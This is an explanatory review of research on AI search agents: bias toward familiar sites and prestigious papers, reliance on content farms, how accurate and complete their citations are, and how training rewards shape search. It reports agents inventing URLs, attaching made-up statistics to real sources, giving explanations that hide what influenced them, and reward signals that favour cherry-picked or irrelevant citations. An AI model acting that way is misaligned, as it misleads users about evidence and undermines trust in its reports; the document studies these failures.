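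In the other experiment, agents chose between two results that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. The researchers kept the text of each result and swapped the site names and addresses. They also showed each pair in both orders.

| Kind of search | Advantage of showing the preferred site's name (points) | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
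| Shopping | 19.2 to 64.7 | 12 of 12 |
| Accommodation | 2.5 to 24.1 | 9 of 12 |
| Research papers | 8.8 to 21.4 | 12 of 12 |

In shopping, the preferred name gave a product a 27.0-point advantage with GPT-5.6-Luna. If the agent always chose one of the two products, it chose the one with the preferred name 63.5% of the time. The name probably matters more here than in the full lists because the agent has only two similar products and little else to decide by.

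Agents also guessed missing facts from the site's name. Some shoppers set a price limit, but the results didn't include prices, so agents reasoned that the preferred site was usually cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products, all five models chose the preferred site less often. The rate fell from 87.6% to 59.3% for Tulu-3-8B, but only from 96.4% to 93.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Guessing the price explains a good part of the preference in some models and very little in others. Telling the agents that the site had no relation to the price made almost no difference.

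### Prestige and research papers

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, ran a similar test with signs of academic prestige. These included where a paper appeared, how many citations it had, and its authors' institutions and h-indexes. (An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers each have at least 20 citations.)

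For each of 250 research questions, eight models had to recommend one of ten computer science papers. The papers were in the prompt, so the models didn't search. The researchers swapped the prestige details between high- and low-prestige papers but kept every title and abstract the same. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases, with rates ranging from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

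Prestige may not have caused all of these changes. The models used their default settings, which usually include some randomness, and the main results don't include a test of how often answers change when the same question is asked twice. Only 40.9% of the changes were towards a paper with a higher score on the researchers' measure of prestige.

The share of recommendations going to each group of papers is better evidence, because random variation should not change it much. High-prestige papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of recommendations with their own details, but 32.5% after the swap. Low-prestige papers made up 20% of the candidates, and their share rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. After the swap, both groups received about what random picking would give them. The swapped details seem to have roughly cancelled out any advantage the high-prestige papers had in their titles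 and abstracts.

Inflating the details of papers of middling prestige had a much weaker effect. Models recommended these papers 27.1% of the time, compared with the 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than expected by chance.

In a pilot study, Jinadu and colleagues estimated that the conference or journal had the most influence of any detail and the authors' institutions had almost none. The pilot used only three small open models, so the order may be different for leading models.

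The models' explanations were a poor guide to what influenced them. When told firmly to judge only the content, they mentioned prestige in 7.6% of explanations, down from 31.6%. Their recommendations still changed after the swap 31.4% of the time, down from 44.2%. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that such instructions reduce mentions of prestige more than they reduce its influence. This may be right, but an instruction to ignore prestige can't remove random changes, so its influence could have fallen by more than these figures suggest.

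A milder instruction not to consider fame or citation counts slightly increased the number of changes in the three leading models. Developers who add such instructions should therefore test whether they work.

### Agents and low-quality sources

Agents can also choose poor sources when better ones are available. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that human testers noticed early versions of the company's research agent consistently choosing content farms. These sites publish large amounts of cheaply produced text written to rank well in search engines. The agents passed over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. A blog can be authoritative if its author is an expert on the subject, even if it has few readers.

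Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped, so the agents could choose better sources at least some of the time, but they didn't do so by default. Anthropic gives no figures, and its account covers versions from before June 2025. The content farms also ranked higher in the search results, so the agents may have been responding to rank more than to the sites themselves.

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested what agents do when every source looks untrustworthy. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one page for each query. In one condition, every page was factually correct but had a sensational style and an address from a list of misleading and fake websites. The questions came from BrowseComp-Plus and from HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia.

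When pages looked untrustworthy, agents based on GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, along with DR Tulu, named a particular source or domain in their queries more often. They also became slightly more likely to include terms such as "official" or "reliable source". When pages looked trustworthy but were irrelevant, the same agents named sources less often. They seem to have looked for a better publisher when the problem was trust, and reworded the subject when it was relevance. Some other agents hardly adapted. Rousseau and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and present it in a chart without exact figures.

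In this experiment, an agent couldn't get a better source by asking for one, because the simulator returned an untrustworthy address for every query, even a search for a government page. On the real web, the same search might well have worked.

GPT-5-mini at its highest reasoning setting reached its limit of 100 searches on 62.7% of questions when the pages looked untrustworthy, compared with 32.0% when they looked trustworthy. The pages' appearance had little effect on Search-R1, which answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly throughout. Search-R1, the less careful agent, looks better on accuracy only because the researchers had made the facts on the untrustworthy-looking pages correct. Ignoring such warning signs on real sites would be much riskier.

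### When a familiar name is good evidence

An agent can't verify everything it reads, so it makes sense to use what it knows about a site. Suppose one site is right about local building costs 90% of the time and another 60%, and they give different costs for the bridge. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of the more reliable site are

(0.9 × 0.4) : (0.1 × 0.6) = 6 : 1

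The probability is about 86%, and the agent can reach this estimate without another search. A name is also harder to fake than a professional-looking page, as long as the agent checks the web address.

Song and colleagues found some support for this use of names. Sites whose results met users' requirements more often tended to have higher preference scores. But meeting a shopper's requirements is different from publishing accurate facts, and Song and colleagues didn't test whether the preferred sites were more accurate.

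A model that learns to treat a name as a sign of quality can keep relying on it when it no longer helps. In one experiment, researchers trained three small models on 5,000 choices between two products, rewarding them for choosing the better one. The products carried invented site names, and one name was on the better product 80% of the time. After training, when the two products were equally good, the models chose the one with that name 70% to 75% of the time. Models trained with the name on the better product half the time showed no preference.

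An agent can make the same mistake with facts. A site's record is most useful before the agent has read the page. Once the agent can see that a newspaper's figure of £2.1 million was a budget and the council's £2.6 million is the audited cost, the newspaper's reputation should hardly matter.

A site's record may also be a poor guide to a particular page. Reddit and YouTube host material from a huge number of people, so a site-wide average is little help in judging one thread or video. A newspaper that reports national politics carefully may be careless about the cost of a small-town bridge.

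Relying on familiar names also puts small and new publishers at a disadvantage, because a model has learned little about their reliability. An agent might pass over the Orrisby accounts for this reason and instead find the same figure in a newspaper and an encyclopedia. If both copied it from one early council announcement, any error in the announcement would appear in both, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

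## How accurate agents' citations are

A citation lets a reader check a claim without repeating the search, but only if the cited page exists and supports the claim. The agent also has to cite a source for every claim that needs one, and the sources have to be accurate, because a reader who checks a claim against a mistaken page will only confirm the mistake. An agent can meet some of these requirements and fail others, so a figure for "citation accuracy" means little unless we know which ones it measures.

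Suppose an agent writes a report on the Orrisby bridge with ten claims that need a source, and gives twelve citations.

| Claims | Citations | Citations that support their claim | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 6 (two each) | 6 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 3 (one each) | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 6 |

Citation support is the share of citations that back their claim, and citation completeness is the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting one:

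support = 9/12 = 75%

completeness = 6/10 = 60%

The agent could raise its support to 100% by deleting the three bad citations, but its completeness would stay at 60%. It could raise both to 100% by also deleting claims 7 to 10, even if the user needed them.

Neither score depends on whether the claims are true. Suppose claim 4 is that the bridge reopened in June 2019, and it cites the local blog that gives this date. The page exists and supports the claim, so the citation counts as correct, even though the bridge actually reopened in September. If the agent had given the right date without a citation, its support score would have fallen to 8/11, or 73%, and its completeness score to 50%.

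### Whether the cited page exists

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested about 23,000 web addresses that ten models had cited while working on *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 research tasks in English and Chinese. When an address failed to open, the researchers looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted the page as real but no longer online if they found a copy, and counted the address as invented if they didn't.

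| Model | Addresses | Failed to open | Once existed | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Across all ten models, between 5.4% and 18.5% of addresses failed, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were probably invented. The two deep research products together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. This gap reflects Gemini more than deep research in general, because Gemini supplied 73% of the deep research addresses. OpenAI's deep research product invented 3.5% of its addresses, which is below the average for ordinary search.

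The label "invented" is also uncertain, because it would include a real page that moved before anyone archived it. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they didn't count pages that blocked their requests, but gaps in the archive raise the rates.

Results from Amani and colleagues can be used to estimate how common these false alarms are. They ran a similar test on cited addresses that had appeared in the chatbots' search results, so the models hadn't made them up. The test still labelled 2.0% of ChatGPT's addresses and 1.7% of DeepSeek's as hallucinated. A rate of 3% could therefore be mostly false alarms, but Gemini's 13.3% is too high to explain this way. For addresses ChatGPT cited from outside its search results, the rate was even lower, at 1.0%, probably because many were Wikipedia pages.

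Rao and colleagues also tested newer models on 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. The share of addresses that failed was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare. These figures include pages that had gone offline as well as invented addresses.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. The researchers gave these three models a tool for checking addresses and had them answer 435 of the questions. The failure rate fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The paper also says that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses were invented after the fix, which is inconsistent with the 0.6% total, but either figure is a large improvement. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did worse because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

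The tool checks only whether a page opens. An agent could pass this check by replacing a dead link with a working page that doesn't support the claim.

### Whether the page supports the claim

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine publicly available search and deep research systems. The set included 168 debate questions that assume one side, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 questions contributed by experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

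GPT-5 split each answer into statements. The researchers then made two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source that the system listed. In the citation grid, *C*ᵢⱼ is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j* and 0 if it doesn't. In the support grid, *F*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the text of source *j* supports statement *i*, whether or not the statement cites it. A language model made these judgments for about 80,000 pairs. The two measures are

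accuracy = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*F*ᵢⱼ / Σ *C*ᵢⱼ

thoroughness = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*F*ᵢⱼ / Σ *F*ᵢⱼ

Accuracy is the share of citations that support their statement, so it is the same as citation support. Thoroughness is the share of all pairs of a statement and a source supporting it that the agent cited. This differs from completeness because if five listed sources give the date the bridge reopened and the agent cites one, the reader has all the support they need, but the thoroughness for that claim is 20%.

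| System | Accuracy | Thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% or 40.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

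The paper gives two figures for Gemini's accuracy, 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. The lower figure fits the text's description of the result as "problematic", a label used only for accuracy below 50%, and the abstract's range of 40% to 80%. But the table marks problematic scores with a symbol, and Gemini's 50.3% doesn't have one, so it's unclear from the paper which figure is right.

Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its average answer has 30.1 statements and roughly six citations, or about 0.2 per statement. At 58.0% accuracy, three or four of those citations support their statement. But only 22.5% of its statements are relevant to the question, and the listed sources support only 2.5% of those. An average answer would then have about 0.17 supported relevant statements, so nearly all the accurate citations would have to be on irrelevant statements. Multiplying averages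 over many answers doesn't give exact results, but this discrepancy is large.

GPT-5's citations were accurate 79.1% of the time in deep research mode, compared with 31.4% with ordinary web search. This comparison is more informative because both modes come from the same company and were tested on the same questions and scored by the same judge.

*DeepResearch Bench* gives higher figures for early versions of two of these products. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched each statement with its cited URL and judged whether the page supported the statement. The pages supported 90.2% of Perplexity's citations and 81.4% of Gemini's. The benchmark also reports effective citations, the average number of supported citations per task, which was 31.3 for Perplexity and 111.2 for Gemini.

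Together, these figures imply that a typical Perplexity report had about three unsupported citations and a typical Gemini report had about 25, though Gemini also gave readers far more evidence.

### Working links, relevant pages and unsupported details

A cited page can be on the right topic without supporting the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. They checked separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's details. The table shows five of the models.

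| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks a few links and finds sensible pages will therefore overestimate how well the citations support the claims. Onweller and colleagues call the last check "Fact Check" and describe its result as factual accuracy, but it compares a claim only with the cited page. It would pass the false June date for the bridge, because the blog gives that date.

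The scoring rules probably make citations look less well supported than a reader would find them. The researchers apply a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in it that has no citation of its own. Suppose an agent writes three sentences, saying that a bridge opened in 1911, closed for repairs in 2018 and reopened on 14 September 2019, and cites a council notice after the third. If the notice mentions only the reopening, the method records one success and two failures. A reader might take the citation to cover only the last sentence, in which case it supports its claim and the first two claims have no source. The score therefore combines whether citations support their claims with whether every claim has a citation.

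The judge also fails a claim if the page doesn't mention it or if the judge is uncertain. This is reasonable, since such a page doesn't give the reader the evidence, but it means the page doesn't necessarily contradict a claim that fails.

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more searching leads to worse citations. They limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls. GPT-5.4's support fell from 78.6% with 2 calls to 45.9% with 10 and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9% over the full range. The share of relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout.

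The researchers attribute the drop to information overload: the more a model reads, the less reliably it tracks which source supplied which fact. This is plausible, but the percentages seem to come from small samples. For example, Claude's scores with 70 calls, 97.9% for relevance and 61.7% for support, exactly match 46 and 29 claims out of 47. Longer runs might also produce longer passages with a single citation at the end, which the scoring rule would penalise. Anyone repeating the test could check this by counting only the sentence directly before each citation.

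### Claims without a supporting citation

Amani and colleagues split chatbots' replies into separate claims and looked for support for each claim, first in the citation that immediately followed it, then in the reply's other citations, and finally in the search results that the chatbot hadn't cited. The replies came from the donated conversations and from the researchers' own tests with the companies' models.

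The citation directly after a claim supported it 30% to 46% of the time, depending on the platform or model. Some other claims had support in a page the chatbot cited elsewhere in the reply. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in uncited search results. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of the pages.

When the only page that supports a claim is uncited, the chatbot may have taken the claim from that page or, if the fact is well known, from its training data. Either way, the reply doesn't show the reader where to check the claim.

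Claims with no support aren't necessarily invented either. The researchers might have been unable to read the page that supported a claim, or the judge might have missed the relevant passage. Amani and colleagues treat these claims as possibly coming from what the model learned in training. That is likely for many of them, but we can't confirm it from the histories.

Their language-model judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time, but on only 30 examples. The annotators agreed with each other 78% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance given how often they used each label. Each platform also had its own judge, to keep private conversations from going to other companies. Some of the difference between ChatGPT and Grok, for example, may therefore come from using GPT-4o-mini to judge one and Grok-3-mini to judge the other.

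Some research agents hardly cite their sources. *DREAM* (2026) evaluates three open-source agents on the English questions from DeepResearch Bench. Smolagents with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.78 for citation integrity and Tongyi DeepResearch scored 1.03, mainly because both rarely connected a claim to a particular source. Yet Smolagents had the highest scores of the three for factuality, writing, reasoning and coverage of key information. A user could get a good report from it but would have to repeat much of the research to check it.

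### Whether supported claims are true

Amani and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with web search to rate the factual accuracy of claims from the donated conversations on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Platform | Supported by the citation after the claim | Supported only by uncited results | No support found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
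| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

Claims with no support had the lowest average accuracy on every platform, although Claude's figure is too imprecise to show a clear difference. Claims supported only by results the chatbot didn't cite were nearly as accurate as those with a good citation. Having evidence therefore seems to matter more for accuracy than citing it.

Part of the difference may come from the grader, which searches the web to check claims. It can most easily confirm facts that are easy to find online, and those facts are also the most likely to appear in the chatbot's search results. A true claim that is hard to find online could lose points with the grader and also lack support in the researchers' check.

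An accurate citation can also point to an unreliable source. If an agent in Shah and Ozgur's experiment cited the false article behind its wrong answer, the citation would pass any test of whether the article supports the answer.

### Why the figures differ

Studies disagree partly because "citation accuracy" can mean either support, the share of citations that support their claim, or completeness, the share of claims needing a source that have adequate support. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) calculated both in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* for AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia. On the same 50 tasks, support was 87.6% and completeness was 64.5%.

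The next table compares the main measures.

| Study | Systems | What the percentage measures | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Ten models on DeepResearch Bench | Cited addresses that fail to open | None, only requests to each address | 5.4% to 18.5% |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | Perplexity and Gemini deep research, early 2025 | Citations that support their statement | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.2% and 81.4% |
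| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Five deep research systems and GPT-5 with search, August 2025 | Citations that support their statement | GPT-5 | 31.4% to 79.1% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Pairs of sentence and citation in which the page supports the sentence, including earlier sentences without citations | A language model | 24.4% to 76.8% |
| Amani and colleagues | Chatbots in donated conversations and tests | All claims that the citation right after them supports | A different model for each platform | 30% to 46% |
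| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source systems, 20 tasks | Sentences needing a source that have adequate citations | GPT-5 mini | 7.1% to 58.7% |

Amani and colleagues' figures look low partly because they include uncited claims, which a study of citation support would leave out.

The result also depends on how researchers count pages they can't read. Suppose two of the three bad citations in the Orrisby report lead to dead pages. Counting them as failures gives a support rate of 9/12, or 75%, while leaving them out gives 9/10, or 90%. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out about 15% of addresses because they couldn't read the pages. Hirsch and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using the copies of pages in each system's own log, so they also judged the text the system received rather than a later version.

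This may help explain Gemini's 81.4% on DeepResearch Bench. Rao and colleagues tested addresses from reports written for that benchmark and found that 18.5% of Gemini's failed. If the benchmark had counted those addresses as failures, Gemini could have scored 81.4% only if almost every page that opened supported its claim. The benchmark probably excluded some dead pages or checked them while they were still online.

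Scores also depend on the judge. In *DeepTRACE*, the language model's labels had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels on 100 pairs, which is enough to detect large differences between systems but not differences of a few points. Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, grade citation quality as one of four parts of a longer rubric, so their scores measure something different. According to Steel.dev, which maintains a *DRACO* leaderboard, changing the judge can shift a system's score by 10 to 25 points. Steel.dev also points out that Perplexity created the benchmark and that Anthropic used one of its own models as the judge when reporting its models' scores.

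Finally, it is safer to compare systems within one study than across studies, because the studies used different questions and product versions. Debate questions, which make up over half of the *DeepTRACE* set, tend to produce broad statements that a single page may only partly support. Gemini's 81.4% comes from an early 2025 version and its 50.3% or 40.3% from August 2025, but we can't conclude that its citations got worse, because the questions and the judge also changed.

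### Where citation errors enter

A wrong citation in a finished report could come from misreading a page, taking bad notes or writing the report badly. Hirsch and colleagues traced these errors on 20 tasks in AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026.

All three systems divide the work between several agents. Searchers extract or summarise the search results, researchers turn these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

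To find out which agent made an error, the study compared each sentence an agent wrote with the material that agent had received, not with the original web pages. If a researcher agent accurately copied a searcher agent's mistake, the error would be counted only against the searcher.

The researchers distinguished four kinds of error. Suppose the orchestrator receives a note that the bridge repair cost £2.6 million, with a citation to the council's accounts. If it writes £3 million, it has made an unsupported claim, which the researchers call a hallucination. If it writes £2.6 million but omits the citation, it has failed to cite its source. If the note had no citation and the orchestrator uses it, it has relied on uncited material. If it combines the cost with a date from another page but cites only the accounts, its citations are insufficient.

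GPT-5 mini carried out the checks. On a sample of 50 sentences from AI-Q, its label exactly matched the human label 76% of the time. The next table shows how often a sentence or extract at each stage contained an error.

| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
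| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's output | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The systems handled single pages well but made many more errors when they combined material from several. AI-Q's notes may also have had weaker results because it uses a small model for them and a stronger one for the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the same system with one model in every role, so they can't separate the two explanations.

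The orchestrator nevertheless accounted for 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, compared with 14.8% for the researchers. One reason is that much of what the researchers write never reaches the report. The method also favours this result because it works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher misstates a cost and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. Some of the sentences counted in the 84.7% may therefore have had earlier problems too.

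The kinds of error differed between systems. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation errors. Almost all of the errors MS-Agent's orchestrator made were citation errors, such as citing the reporter's internal notes instead of web pages. The claim may be correct, but a reader can't check those notes. For TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it.

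A citation error may need only a better link between the claim and a page the system has already read, but an invented statistic has to be removed from the report.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher agents' notes. In the other, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

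| Version of AI-Q | Completeness | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Both changes seemed to help, and scores for the overall quality of the reports stayed about the same. But the standard errors for completeness are between 3 and 4 points, so a gain of 5 points could be due to chance. The extracts are still a promising fix because they let the orchestrator write from the material with the fewest errors. They also avoid a round of summarising that could drop a qualification, such as the fact that £2.1 million was only a budget.

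## How training rewards shape search effort and use of evidence

Many of an agent's habits could come from its training. The scoring rule in reinforcement learning can affect how long an agent searches and how it uses evidence. The best way to measure this effect is to train the same model under different scoring rules, which researchers have done mostly with small open models.

### Learning from people's preferences

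Nakano and colleagues first trained WebGPT by imitation. People used its text browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and GPT-3 learned to predict the commands they had issued. This taught the model to use the browser, but Nakano and colleagues thought imitation alone was unlikely to make it much better than the people it imitated.

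WebGPT's developers asked people to compare about 21,500 pairs of answers, and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those written by the people who had demonstrated the task 56% of the time.

The raters judged each answer using the references the model had collected, because checking every claim from scratch is slow and subjective. Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. If an agent found one page saying the Orrisby bridge reopened in June and another saying September, its answer could look more convincing if it quoted only the page that agreed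 with it.

The researchers saw early signs of cherry-picking in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question. This is weak evidence, since the tendency could have come from GPT-3 or the human demonstrators.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, provide more direct evidence about what people reward. On their website, users asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the better one. The researchers collected 12,652 votes in spring 2025 and estimated how each feature of an answer related to users' preferences. In its usual form, their model is

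P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* + *βd*))

Here *s* is the difference in overall strength between the two models, *d* is the standardised difference in a feature such as the number of citations, and *β* measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. *β* was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant citations. If two models are equally strong and *d* is 1, either value raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant association with votes.

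Training a model on votes like these could teach it to add citations whether or not they support its claims. But the votes don't prove that irrelevant citations cause people to prefer an answer. Users also favoured longer answers, and answers with many citations may have had other appealing qualities. The analysis of whether citations supported claims covers only about 800 conversations, and a language model judged the citations. WebGPT's raters had detailed instructions to look for trustworthy support, while the website's users could vote for any reason.

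### Rewarding only the final answer

If a question has a known answer, a program can score the agent without human raters. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, give an early example of this outcome-reward training:

1. The model reads a question and writes out its reasoning. When it writes a search query between two markers, the software pauses it, runs the search, and inserts three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
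2. The model continues writing, and can search again, until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit.
3. A program compares the answer with the reference answer. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make what it wrote in successful runs more likely and what it wrote in failed runs less likely.

The adjustment leaves out the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.1% exact matches across seven benchmarks when the passages were left out and 34.3% when they were included. A model of the same size that retrieved documents only once, without this training, scored 30.4%. The trained model also learned to search more often as training went on. *ReSearch* (2025) likewise uses simple rewards for final outcomes to train a model to search, without examples of the reasoning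 steps.

One common algorithm for the last step, which both projects used, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the others:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its advantage. Training makes the model's choices in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an agent makes four attempts to find the year the Orrisby bridge reopened.

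| Attempt | What the agent does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searches once and guesses from the planned date | 2019 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Searches three times and confirms the year in the council notice | 2019 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Searches once and guesses | 2018 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Searches three times and trusts a history site that has the wrong year | 2020 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so an attempt with a reward of 1 has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and an attempt with a reward of 0 has an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The lucky guess in attempt A gets as much reinforcement as the checked answer in attempt B. The same advantage applies to everything the model wrote in an attempt, so training also reinforces any pointless search in B and discourages any sensible search in D.

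Jin and colleagues' version of GRPO also averages over the tokens that the model wrote in each attempt. It therefore reinforces each token in a short correct attempt more strongly than each token in a long correct one, which slightly favours guessing.

Outcome rewards can favour checking evidence over guessing. If guesses are right half the time and checked answers are right 90% of the time, checking earns more reward over thousands of questions. But outcome rewards encourage checking only to the extent that it changes the final answer. Once an agent can reliably guess the answers to a set of questions, all its attempts earn a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing more from those questions about using evidence.

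Jin and colleagues mostly used a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict how well an attempt will turn out. These predictions let PPO give different amounts of credit to different steps. But they also depend on the final reward, so they don't distinguish a well-supported answer from a lucky one if both are equally likely to match the reference answer.

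### Why agents learn to search too much

An outcome reward gives an agent no reason to limit its searches. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the searches of an agent trained with only this kind of reward. By step 50, the agent searched in almost every attempt, even on questions it could have answered from memory. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

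To reduce searching, Tang and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the reward each time the agent searched. The agent searched far less, but it became less accurate than the agent trained without a penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each search costs 0.1, and an agent that is still learning answers correctly 10% of the time without searching and 30% of the time with three searches. Its average reward is

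without searching: 0.10

with three searches: 0.30 − 0.30 = 0

The agent gets more reward by not searching. With more practice, its three searches might have led to the right answer 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.50, but it doesn't get that practice once it stops searching.

A fixed penalty also does not adjust for what the agent knows, which changes during training. The share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

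Tang and colleagues' training method, SAAS, tries to penalise only unneeded searches. The agent attempts each question several times with search and several times without. If at least two attempts without search succeed, the method penalises every search on that question. If no attempt without search succeeds but at least one with search does, it penalises only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. The penalties apply only to correct answers and begin only after the agent's accuracy has stopped improving.

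The next table compares SAAS with three other ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model. StepSearch and HiPRAG reward individual search steps as well as the final answer.

| Training method | Right answers | Searches per question | Searches made after finding enough evidence | Needless searching on questions answerable from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 18.9% | 82.8% |
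| StepSearch | 47.6% | 1.69 | 24.3% | 99.9% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 19.5% | 100.0% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 6.3% | 45.9% |

SAAS used fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG and was only about a point less accurate. HiPRAG's agent still searched on every question it could have answered from memory, even though its step rewards are meant to discourage unnecessary searches. Scoring individual steps therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid them.

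The timing of the penalties also mattered. With a smaller model, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9% when the penalties applied from the start, as we would expect from the calculation above.

SAAS can still teach an agent to skip useful checks. In the bridge example, the correct attempt with the fewest searches is the lucky guess, which used one. Attempt B used three, so a penalty of 0.1 per extra search would reduce its reward to 0.8. The four rewards would then be 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, giving advantages of about +1.21, +0.77, −0.99 and −0.99, so training would now reinforce the guess more than the checked answer.

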